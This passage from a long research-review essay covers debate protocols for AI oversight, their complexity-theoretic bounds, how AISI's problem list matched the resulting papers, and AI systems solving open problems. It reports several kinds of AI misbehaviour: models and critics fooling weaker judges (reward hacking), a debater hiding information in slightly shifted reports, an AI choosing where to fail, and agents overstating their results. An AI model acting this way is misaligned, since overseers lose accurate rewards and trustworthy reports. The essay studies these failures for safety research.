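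2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that one.

After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

To measure sensitivity, call a set B of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to everything in B would reverse the result. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ and solves this linear program:

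minimise Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 for every i and Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The smallest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Complexity theorists usually define it through a partner program that gives weights to the blocks instead and has the same optimal value:

maximise Σ_B w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive block B and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every i.

The weights tᵢ tell Bob where to look for false answers, and the weights w_B describe how a liar could best hide them.

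Suppose Alice and Bob will accept a claim in social science if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says 66 do. The majority disappears only if at least 17 of those 66 answers are false, so Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. No smaller total would work, because a liar could choose the 17 papers at random. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, each of them needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

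| Papers Alice counts as support, out of 99 | False answers needed to overturn the claim | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

The sensitivity falls very quickly once Alice has a few papers to spare. She does not need overwhelming evidence, only a margin.

The linear program also shows how likely Bob is to catch a lie. Suppose that Alice's main claim is false, and let B be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly. Correcting all of those answers would reverse the result, so B is a sensitive block and its weights add up to at least 1. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability tᵢ divided by the total weight, which is at most ρ. His chance of picking something in B is therefore

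Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ / Σⱼ tⱼ ≥ 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice has to defend another false answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the chance that she is still defending a false answer, or has already lost, is at least ρ^(−d). Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, and he never needs to know which answers are false.

With three levels and a limit of 4, each debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie. The debaters can raise this to 99% with 293 debates, each ending in one human judgment, while checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments. Alice saves less because she answers 297 sub-claims per debate, or up to about 87,000 in all. With a limit of 50, reaching 99% would take about 576,000 debates, so the protocol would hardly be worth using.

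Doubly-efficient debate on the same tree of claims could reduce the human's work to a single judgment. But the debaters would have to work through the whole tree, which is usually too large.

Alice's argument about the factors of x fails under these rules because every range has to be free of factors. With ten ranges ρ is 10, and with a million it is a million. The same argument would fail even if x were prime, but an honest Alice could then use a more stable one, such as the Miller-Rabin test. The test consists of many separate trials, and a number that is not prime fails at least three-quarters of the possible ones. If Alice says that x passed 100 randomly chosen trials, and the rule requires a majority, 50 of her answers would have to be false to overturn the claim, so ρ is only 2. Barnes worries about true claims that have no more stable argument.

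The new protocol also removes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee covers each individual question, not just the average, and honesty is a dominant strategy. Whatever the other player does, an honest Alice always wins if her claim is true and she can find splits within the limit, and an honest Bob has his chance of catching her if it is false. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they ran no experiments. However, Bob's calculation could require a lot of computation. A majority vote is easy to analyse, but an arbitrary rule with q sub-claims can have nearly 2^q sensitive blocks.

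### Why black-box protocols can't do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that no cleverer set of rules will help much while the human remains a black box. For example, if 66 papers support the claim in a single vote, someone who wants to secretly overturn the result can choose 17 of them at random to be false. A checker who examines m papers then finds a false one with probability at most 17m/66, or m/ρ.

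They extend this argument to a tree of d levels in which each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. For any checker who asks the human m questions, some alternative set of human judgments reverses the correct answer to the main claim but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. A checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both situations therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

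The checker has to ask at least 52 questions to be right 90% of the time with ρ = 4 and d = 3. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help, and can question Alice at length. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

The lower bound grows at the same rate as the resources the new protocol needs, so theorists have little to gain from adjusting the rules further. They can instead look for questions with less sensitive arguments, or assume something about human judgment beyond the fact that people answer questions. The theorem IP = PSPACE relies on the second approach, because the verifier has access to the formula and can translate it into algebra. Doing the same for human judgment would require being able to "read the code" behind it, which Li and colleagues consider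 implausible.

They hope that a weaker assumption might be enough. In a related paper they describe, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi do without a second debater if the computation can tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers or if the oracle has a simple algebraic structure. The tolerance condition is closely related to low sensitivity. The algebraic condition no longer treats the oracle as a black box, but nobody has shown that human judgments have such a structure.

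### How much of a debate a judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how few bits of a debate a judge can read and still decide it correctly. They call this number the debate query complexity, or DQC. Their main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole calculation and the other points to a mistake.

Suppose that a circuit with s gates computes the answer to a question. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If the final answer is wrong, at least one output does not follow from that gate's inputs, and Bob writes down the gate's number. The judge reads this number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs. So

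DQC ≤ log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits.

The same method also applies to the long calculation that the judge may have to do after hearing both sides in the original version of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let Alice write out that calculation too, and Bob points to a mistake in it if there is one. The judge's calculation takes polynomial time, so its circuit has polynomial size, and the logarithm of that size is O(log n). The judge therefore needs to read only O(log n) bits for any problem in PSPACE.

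They also proved a converse. A judge who reads a · log₂ n bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can follow at most n^a paths and so can look at fewer than n^a places in the debate. The debaters can skip everything else, and a polynomial-size table can describe the judge. The problems that a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the version of PSPACE in which the algorithm also gets a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input.

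Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an input of a million bits, where they say a judge needs only "around 20 queries" however hard the problem is. That is about the minimum, because any problem whose answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input requires the judge to read at least log₂ n bits. The number guaranteed to be enough depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. For a circuit with n³ gates, the formula gives about 63 bits, which is still very few.

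Slightly stronger lower bounds on DQC would imply new lower bounds on circuit size. This would be an unusual way to prove them, because it involves measuring how much a judge reads instead of analysing circuits directly. The link could also mean that good lower bounds on DQC are as hard to prove as new circuit lower bounds.

These results are much further from practice than one would expect from the title. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the obfuscated arguments problem never arises. The debaters need less power when the circuit is small enough for them to run, but many problems in PSPACE probably have no such circuit.

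Cross-examination also requires everyone to know the circuit that describes the judge. Nobody has such a description of a person, and the lower bound for sensitive debate rules out this kind of knowledge. A bit that the judge reads also differs from a human judgment, because checking one gate is trivial, while deciding whether a social science paper is sound might take an expert a week. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters, opaque judges and questions about human values among their open problems.

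### Learning what will convince the judge

All these theorems describe what happens once the debaters play well, but debate is meant to train them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists, because they don't initially know how the judge will respond to their arguments.

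The theorists model training as a sequence of questions. For each one, a Proposer suggests a yes-or-no answer, the Proposer and a Responder exchange arguments, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. They see the verdict but never the true answer. The theorists count how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

A small example shows that how developers score the debaters matters a great deal. The debaters face the same question repeatedly, and the Proposer can use one of two arguments. One leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the Responder says, while the other leads the judge to agree with the Responder.

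Suppose the developers judge the Responder only by how many debates it loses. In the worst case, the Proposer uses the decisive argument every time, and the Responder loses every debate whatever it does. All its strategies then score the same, including always agreeing with the Proposer. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with both the wrong answer and the wrong argument. If the Responder always agrees, the Proposer then wins every debate and has no reason to change. The expected number of wrong answers over 1,000 rounds is therefore at least 250.

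Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the debates that the Responder could have won. Contradicting the Proposer then becomes the best strategy, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

Opposition can still be worse than cooperation. In another example, the answer to every numbered question is no, and the debaters know this. The judge will insist on that answer only if the Proposer makes the right one of two arguments, and which one is right varies unpredictably from question to question. The debaters don't know the answer to one special question, but the judge always decides it correctly. Debaters who cooperate say no to every numbered question and learn the answer to the special question the first time it comes up, so they make at most one mistake.

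Opposing debaters care about winning, and the Proposer can't guarantee that it will lose fewer than half of the debates over numbered questions. Any strategy that guarantees losing no more than half therefore counts as optimal. Lechner and colleagues prove that debaters with optimal strategies can answer half of the questions incorrectly.

They conclude that developers should explore training with cooperating AI systems. The example shows that adversarial training can waste information, but it gives little reason to abandon that training. The cooperating debaters in the example share the goal of making few mistakes, which developers can't reward directly because nobody sees the true answers. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for cases where people couldn't assume that an AI wanted to be right.

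The results about unreliable judges seem more important for safety. For a given set of judges, let d be the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee with a deterministic strategy when every verdict is correct. Lechner and colleagues prove that when k verdicts are wrong, for every d there is a set of judges for which all strategies make at least on the order of dk mistakes. They also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average, so the lower bound is nearly the best possible.

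In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers, k errors in those answers add only about k mistakes, plus some smaller terms. The debaters in this model can do much worse. If d is 10 and 100 of 100,000 verdicts are wrong, they may make on the order of 1,000 mistakes. Leaving constants aside, an error rate of 0.1% in the verdicts becomes 1% in the answers. This is a worst case, and real judges' errors may cause fewer mistakes. But someone writing a safety case can't assume that an AI trained by a nearly reliable judge will be equally reliable.

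### How the papers match AISI's list

The Alignment Project's complexity-theory page has ten subproblems about debate protocols, and the four papers bear on six of them. The table has seven rows because AISI put the questions about exponential time and the definition of stability in one subproblem.

| Subproblem | Relevant work | How far it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Is the definition of stability the right one? | Sensitive debate, corrected prover-estimator paper | Largely answered for black-box judges |
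| Can the prover manage with less accurate probabilities? | Sensitive debate | Yes, because Bob chooses the next sub-claim |
| Can the debaters manage with less computing power? | Sensitive debate | In part: Bob no longer needs a large estimator |
| Can theorists reduce the bound on the estimator's size, or prove that it is tight? | Sensitive debate | Not answered, but the new protocol has no estimator |
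| Does finding the estimator take exponential time? | Sensitive debate | Not answered, for the same reason |
| Can a protocol bring back counterarguments and cross-examination? | Query complexity | In part, for all-powerful debaters only |
| Can a protocol guard against systematic human error? | Learning through debate | Not answered, but it shows how much damage wrong verdicts can do |

None of the papers solves the other four problems, which concern exploration hacking, deliberate mistakes, Bayesian versions of the theory, and theorems that turn unstable arguments into stable ones.

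Most of the progress came from the paper on sensitive debate, which replaced the protocol AISI had asked about. AISI wanted to know how to improve Bob's estimator, and Li and colleagues found a protocol in which Bob does not estimate anything. Two of the more precise questions on the list therefore matter less now, although nobody has answered them. A funder who paid only for answers to the questions as written might have paid nothing for this paper.

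The work on query complexity and learning also fits two of AISI's vaguer questions about prover-verifier games: what guarantees are possible, and whether there are good protocols for training a prover. Almost any theorem in the area would fit these questions, so the match is weak evidence that the list guided the work.

### Who wrote the papers and who paid

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, who work at Google DeepMind, wrote the original prover-estimator paper with Irving, who was at AISI, so it had no outside authors. The paper appeared before the August 2025 list, and many of the list's questions came from it. The outside researchers who co-wrote the paper on sensitive debate, Lijie Chen, Li and Xun, also corrected the main theorem of the prover-estimator paper.

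That paper's acknowledgements do not mention AISI or its grants. A grant that Scott Aaronson holds from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supported Li, and an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation supported Xun. Li and Xun are both at Aaronson's university, and in 2008 Aaronson defined a quantity that is essentially the same as Bob's linear program. The paper does not describe how Li and Xun found the problem, but Aaronson seems more likely than the list to have led them to it. If so, OpenAI's decision to hire him in 2022 may have contributed more to the result than the list did.

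The paper on query complexity has six authors, and two of them, Mario Szegedy of Rutgers University and Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa, come from outside AISI and Google DeepMind. Szegedy shared the 2001 Gödel Prize for work on the PCP theorem, which is about proofs that a verifier can check by reading only a few bits. The paper addresses a similar question about debates, and it uses a theorem that Newman published in 1991 to compare judges who flip coins with judges who don't. Both therefore worked close to their specialities, which fits Myers's findings. The paper has no funding statement. Szegedy also commented on the prover-estimator paper, so he had direct contact with the team.

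The learning paper has four authors, none of whom works at AISI or Google DeepMind. They are at the Vector Institute, McMaster University, York University and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Their funding came mainly from Canadian research bodies, though Vinayak Pathak also had support from Coefficient Giving and from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the other British public funder in this area. Their acknowledgements do not name AISI either, but a theorist who found a problem on AISI's website would have no particular reason to thank anyone for it.

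## Checking whether a solved problem helps

The debate papers answer several of AISI's questions, but a funder also needs to know what those answers are worth to a safety argument. Four questions are enough for a first judgment:

1. Which step of which argument does the result support? The answer should be a sentence that someone might write in a safety case.
2. Which assumptions does the theorem add? These include assumptions built into the model, such as a judge who never makes mistakes.
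3. Could a real system meet those assumptions, or could someone test whether it does?
4. Is the step now stronger, unchanged or out of reach?

A claim that something is "out of reach" needs some care, because impossibility results have assumptions too. For a counterexample or a lower bound, the third question becomes whether real systems resemble the problematic case. The organisation that publishes a problem should answer the first question in advance, because a solver who has spent a year on a theorem can usually find some step that it supports.

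### Logical induction

The step in MIRI's argument was to explain how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove or disprove. Garrabrant and colleagues described a method that a program could follow, at least in principle.

The theorem in "Logical Induction" does badly on the third question because it assumes unlimited computing time and guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. No trader can make unlimited profits in a finite number of days, so a system could give absurd probabilities for its first million days and still meet the criterion. No finite test could show whether a real system meets it. Testers could check something simpler, such as whether a language model's probabilities for the ten possible values of a digit add up to one, but that would not require logical induction.

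MIRI's step is stronger because people who design practical reasoners now have an ideal to approximate, but no step in a safety case for a real system has changed.

### The ELK counterexamples

ARC's entrants tried to support the step "training in this way produces a reporter that answers honestly". ARC wanted this to be true in every world it could imagine. It credited six strategies and, for each one, described a world in which the strategy fails.

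Each counterexample assumes something about its world, such as an efficient hidden code or a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. If such worlds are possible, these strategies cannot have a worst-case guarantee. This does not change the broader step, that developers know some way to train an honest reporter.

An experimenter could test whether real models resemble the counterexamples, for instance by training a reporter on a language model and measuring how often a correct answer flips when the model's internal state barely changes. If such flips are rare, a penalty on sudden changes might work well in practice, though it might still fail on the next model.

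Judging ELK by these four questions undervalues it in one respect, because a clearly stated problem can change what people work on without changing any step of an argument. The essay *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* is very sceptical of ARC's later mathematics but still lists ELK among Paul Christiano's useful conceptual contributions. A funder who wants to change what people work on should look at who takes up the problem afterwards.

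### The sensitivity bound for debate

The first question is easy to answer for debate, because Buhl and colleagues drew a diagram of their argument. One of the evidence boxes in the diagram is for a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, the exhaustive procedure that explores every argument. Li and colleagues provide a better proof for that box.

Their result also affects the claim that training can find the right strategies in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues supported this claim with a theorem about games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Honesty is a dominant strategy in the new protocol, so a developer no longer needs that theorem, but still needs evidence that training finds the honest strategy.

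The new protocol adds the assumption that people can easily check whether a proposed split is valid under the agreed rule for combining sub-claims. This is plausible when the rule is a majority vote among published papers, but much less plausible when the sub-claims are a dozen loosely related reasons for thinking a research plan is sound.

Buhl and colleagues also worried that a debater might use the same word in different senses in different sub-claims. A judge who sees only one branch of the argument would miss the change in meaning. Prover-estimator debate does not prevent this, and the new protocol also shows the judge only one branch at a time.

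The assumption that people judge the final claims correctly matters more than it may seem. Suppose that people misjudge 1% of final claims at random. In the earlier example with 293 debates, the chance that a completely truthful Alice loses at least one is then

1 − 0.99^293 ≈ 0.95.

If one loss is enough to reject Alice's answer, the protocol will reject almost every true answer. A developer could allow a few losses, but would then need more debates to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one. Random human errors may cancel out during training, as Buhl and colleagues expected, because training averages many rewards, but under a single-loss rule one error can be enough to reject a true answer.

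Sensitivity is testable, since anyone who has the argument and the rule can calculate it. Small differences in sensitivity greatly change the number of debates needed. With five levels, a 99% chance of catching a lie takes 146 debates if the sensitivity is 2, 1,117 if it is 3, and 4,714 if it is 4.

| | Logical induction | ELK counterexamples | Sensitivity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | A limited reasoner can have sensible probabilities for unproved statements | A given training strategy produces an honest reporter | Debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive procedure |
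| Main assumptions | Unlimited time; guarantees only in the long run | The imagined world is possible | Low sensitivity; an easily checked rule; correct human judgments |
| Can anyone test them? | No | In part, by studying real models | Yes |
| Verdict | Stronger in MIRI's argument, unchanged in any safety case | Out of reach in the worst case for six strategies, otherwise unchanged | Stronger where sensitivity is low; much cheaper black-box protocols are out of reach |
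| Who solved it | Scott Garrabrant, who came to MIRI through a local group, and four co-authors | ARC's researchers, in response to 197 proposals | Three university researchers and one at Google DeepMind |
| Time since the question appeared | 21 months | About two months, to the contest deadline | 14 months |

### What experiments show about debate

Several groups tested debate on current models in 2026. They used simpler formats than the recursive protocols in the theorems, but their results are relevant to the same assumptions.

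The most direct evidence about human judges is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants made 507 decisions on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

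This is good news for debate, but 57.6% is far from the perfect judging that the theorems assume. Groups that used weighted voting did better, at 65.3%. Carro and colleagues' participants judged whole debates on difficult subjects. They might make far fewer mistakes on the small final claims of a recursive debate, but that error rate needs to be measured before anyone treats it as zero.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments on programming and logic problems, the stronger model in each of five pairs debated and the weaker one judged. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly because the judge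 accepted fewer wrong answers.

In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. In the theorems, by contrast, debate is powerful because it continues for many rounds. Elasky and colleagues say they tested only one prerequisite of AISI's safety case: that debate helps a weak judge label answers correctly where someone can check them.

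Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a model through debate. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the model trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the correct answers. Its accuracy with a critic also stayed near the peak, which is probably the more useful finding, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

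The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this also left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The debate theorems that treat the judge's answers as the truth do not account for this failure.

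Debate also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) supports this, since models were most persuasive when they argued for what they believed. However, they could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when arguing for the opposite side. Less encouragingly, Carro and colleagues found that when several copies of one AI judge discussed a debate, a minority that began with the right answer gave way more often than a minority that began with the wrong one. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models.

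None of these experiments measured sensitivity, although UK AISI asked for a test of stability in May 2025. Code review would be a good place to start. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a debater could defend its code by providing many tests, so that its case does not rest on any one. Experimenters could calculate how many test results would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that the code works, then falsify that many results and see whether judges changed their minds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on query complexity also leaves open whether judges of debates between real models can manage with as few queries as the theory predicts.

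### Criticism of asymptotic guarantees

The debate theorems are meant to provide asymptotic guarantees, and few people have published criticism of this approach. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated that 5 to 10 full-time researchers were working on it and listed only one critique, which was AISI's own.

AISI worried mainly about the small fraction ε of cases that such a guarantee does not cover. Learning theory normally treats these failures as random, but a capable AI might choose where to fail. Buhl and colleagues therefore chose a setting in which even deliberate errors should be too few to cause a disaster. This approach does not help where a single error could be catastrophic. Irving suggested that learning theorists might be able to say something about the remaining errors, but nobody has yet turned this suggestion into a theorem that could be used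 in a safety case.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) raises an objection that would apply even if every verdict were correct. A debater can usually win in several ways, and it can choose among them to influence the judge for its own purposes. The paper's example is a version of doubly-efficient debate in which one debater reports probabilities and the judge penalises only errors above a threshold. The debater can convey information about an unrelated matter by shifting each report slightly while keeping its errors below the threshold.

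The information grows with the square of the shift and in proportion to the number of rounds. Halving the shift therefore cuts the information per round to about a quarter, but a debate four times as long restores the total. Holland and colleagues propose an extra check for shifts that persist over several rounds. The check makes this particular strategy harder but gives the judge more work.

Buhl and colleagues had already noticed that a research paper could mislead people without containing a false statement, which is one reason AISI's list includes unexploitable search. Holland and colleagues show more precisely that a developer can't conclude a system is safe because its answers are correct without some assumption about how the AI chooses among correct answers.

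*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that deep learning has advanced almost entirely through empirical work, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and predicts that alignment will be similar. The essay is about ARC's heuristic arguments, but the point applies equally to theorems about debate. AISI answers that experiments on today's models may not be strong enough evidence about future ones, and that a guarantee would be only one part of a safety case. Kenton and colleagues' work gives some support to both sides. The idea of training through a debate game came with a theoretical argument, but they found the word limit that made it work by trial and error.

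### How the wording shaped the answers

The three results have different weaknesses, and each weakness matches something that the solvers were free to ignore.

- MIRI asked for a method with desirable properties and was happy to assume unlimited computing power. It got a proof that such a method exists, with an algorithm that nobody can run.
- ARC asked for strategies that survive every counterexample, however unlikely. It got a catalogue of failures that does not show which ones to expect in practice.
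- AISI asked theorists to improve a theorem in which the human is a black box and always right. It got a better protocol and a lower bound, neither of which deals with human error.

Some cases do not fit this pattern. MIRI's questions about shutdown were as loosely worded as its questions about probability, but they were followed by Thornley's impossibility theorem and the Berkeley group's simple model of an off switch. Kumar and Fallenstein's work for MIRI involved software that people could use.

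Nobody has proved or refuted ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, although it is at least as precise as AISI's questions about debate, which led to a series of theorems. Besides the conditional result posted on a forum, Arb Research lists a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson that relates the conjecture to wide neural networks. A precise question seems to lead to theorems quickly only if solvers already have suitable tools, as Li and colleagues did with fractional block sensitivity.

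The most interesting exception is *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), by three MIT theorists whom the Alignment Project supported. They worked on doing without a second debater rather than improving a debate protocol. They objected that debate needs two equally capable AIs, at least one of which is truthful.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single AI can't convince a weak verifier about every computation, essentially because the verifier would have to check every human judgment if the result depended on all of them. If the result stays the same when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, one of Chen and colleagues' protocols needs a number of human judgments proportional to 1/ε. Their protocol for oracles with a simple algebraic structure needs only one query, but it assumes the AI has limited computing power. It suits databases better than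 human judgment, because people can convert a database into the required form.

So the list did not lead these theorists to work on debate, even though most of its more precise entries are about debate. But the AISI team did influence them with its claim, which they cite, that any proof system relevant to AI safety "must relativize", meaning that it must still work when the computation consults a black box. They kept this requirement and dropped the second debater. A clearly stated requirement may direct theorists better than a detailed problem, because it leaves them free to find a different method.

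The solvers' habits could also explain the whole pattern. Complexity theorists like to match a protocol with a lower bound whatever problem they are given, and logicians are used to existence proofs that nobody can run. A list's wording affects which of these people read it, and three cases are too few to separate this effect from the wording's effect on what they do after reading it. Someone writing a list can use the pattern whichever explanation is right. For example, if human error matters to the safety argument, it should be in the problem statement, because solvers can skip a separate entry.

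### What weakens the comparison

AISI's fund awarded over a hundred times as much money as ARC's contest, and MIRI offered solvers none. AISI also published its list more than ten years after MIRI's, when many more theorists had heard of alignment. Few people in the field were working on theory even then, though. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people worked on adjusting models' behaviour after observing their output, compared with at most ten on either asymptotic guarantees or ARC's kind of explanation.

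The organisers did much of the work themselves. MIRI hired Garrabrant, ARC's own researchers wrote the counterexamples, and Jonah Brown-Cohen helped write both the debate protocol that AISI wanted to improve and the one that replaced it. The comparison therefore shows more about how organisations work on problems they have chosen than about how outsiders respond to a published list.

Some of the work, such as Silverstein's on her optimiser and perhaps Li's on debate, would probably have happened without the lists. Logical induction and the sensitivity bound are also among the best products of their lists, so a typical entry would look worse on all four questions.

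AISI's longer list is also only 16 months old, and the projects AISI funded can last up to two years. Anyone who judged MIRI's agenda at the same age, in April 2016, would have missed its best result, logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues released five months later.

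## Which listed problems to give to AI systems

ARC and AISI wrote their lists for human theorists, but by late 2026 AI systems were also solving open problems. The mathematician Gil Kalai had run two online projects, in 2010 and 2015–16, each inviting anyone to work on a hard problem. Neither project settled its problem. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated papers that resolved both, as Kalai reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

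### Two kinds of success

One of Kalai's problems is about polyhedra, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and three edges are enough to get from any corner to any other. Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough for a shape with n sides in d dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, so mathematicians asked instead whether some polynomial in n and d is always enough. OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial is always enough.

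The question matters for linear programming because the simplex method, as theorists usually describe it, moves along edges from corner to corner. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the result without looking at the proof because it was computer-checked in Lean. The same release included an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have.

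Huiberts thinks the Hirsch result has limited practical relevance. The smallest shape in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real simplex programs use tricks that the theoretical description leaves out. One trick is to change the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods run in polynomial time when they do this. Like some of the debate theorems, the Hirsch result settles a precise question about a model that leaves out much of what happens in practice.

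*On the Hardness of Optimal CNOT Circuits* (Pavlogiannis, 2026) describes a more ordinary use of AI. A CNOT gate adds one bit to another, and the problem is to decide whether K such gates are enough to carry out a given transformation. Pavlogiannis chose a family of transformations and told Claude Opus 5.5 to prove that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for that family. Pavlogiannis also told it to simplify an older proof using a particular technique. Pavlogiannis then polished the results and took responsibility for them, but published "with some diffidence", partly because two earlier papers, which had also used AI, already had the main theorem.

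### A conjecture that ARC lost

No AI system seems to have settled a problem on ARC's or AISI's published lists by early December 2026. The closest case is a conjecture that ARC was about to publish.

It grew out of ARC's work on estimating what a network does without running it. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) proposed the "matching sampling principle", which holds that for any computation with a random input, some "mechanistic" method estimates the average output at least as well as random sampling does. For example, a logical formula might have 100 randomly chosen conditions, each of which rules out one-eighth of all possible inputs. If we treat the conditions as independent, we can estimate without sampling that (7/8)^100 of inputs, or about 1.6 in a million, satisfy all of them.

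The difficulty is that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", as Winer (2026) admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Roughly, a mechanistic method never assumes that unobserved behaviour will resemble observed behaviour.

ARC hoped to avoid having to define it. With n random samples, the expected squared error of an estimate is σ²/n, where σ² measures how much the output varies. Adding this up over every n gives

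σ² · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which grows without limit, though slowly: after a million terms it is only about 14.4σ². If the squared error fell slightly faster, for instance in proportion to 1/(n · (log n)²), the total would be finite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always achieves a finite total. It could then have asked AI systems to search for any method that did so, without explaining what "mechanistic" meant.

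ARC researchers found such methods for several problems, including random formulas like the one above. But about six months into their work on the topic, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that they have verified it in Lean. The counterexample disproves only a version of the claim that concerns how many queries an estimator must make. The main conjecture, which concerns computation, is very likely false too, though disproving it may require an extra assumption. The counterexample does not refute the original matching sampling principle.

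ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues call this a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

The proposed substitute for a definition was also flawed because methods that are not mechanistic can satisfy it. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly instead of choosing them at random, often achieve a finite total too. An AI system told only to beat random sampling could therefore have returned a better way of choosing samples, which would explain nothing about the network. ARC still sometimes finds the test useful as a hint for AI systems, but no longer prioritizes this direction.

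### Open-ended research

AI systems have a weaker record on problems where nobody has stated precisely what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes an attempt to have two models invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

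AI systems do better at choosing experiments when the goal is fixed. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight AI research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

Some alignment problems also have a fixed goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, and measured their progress on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner contrast these tasks with eliciting latent knowledge, where success is hard to measure.

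This suggests sorting a list by how someone would recognise an answer, and not by how hard or important each problem looks.

### What to try now, and what to define first

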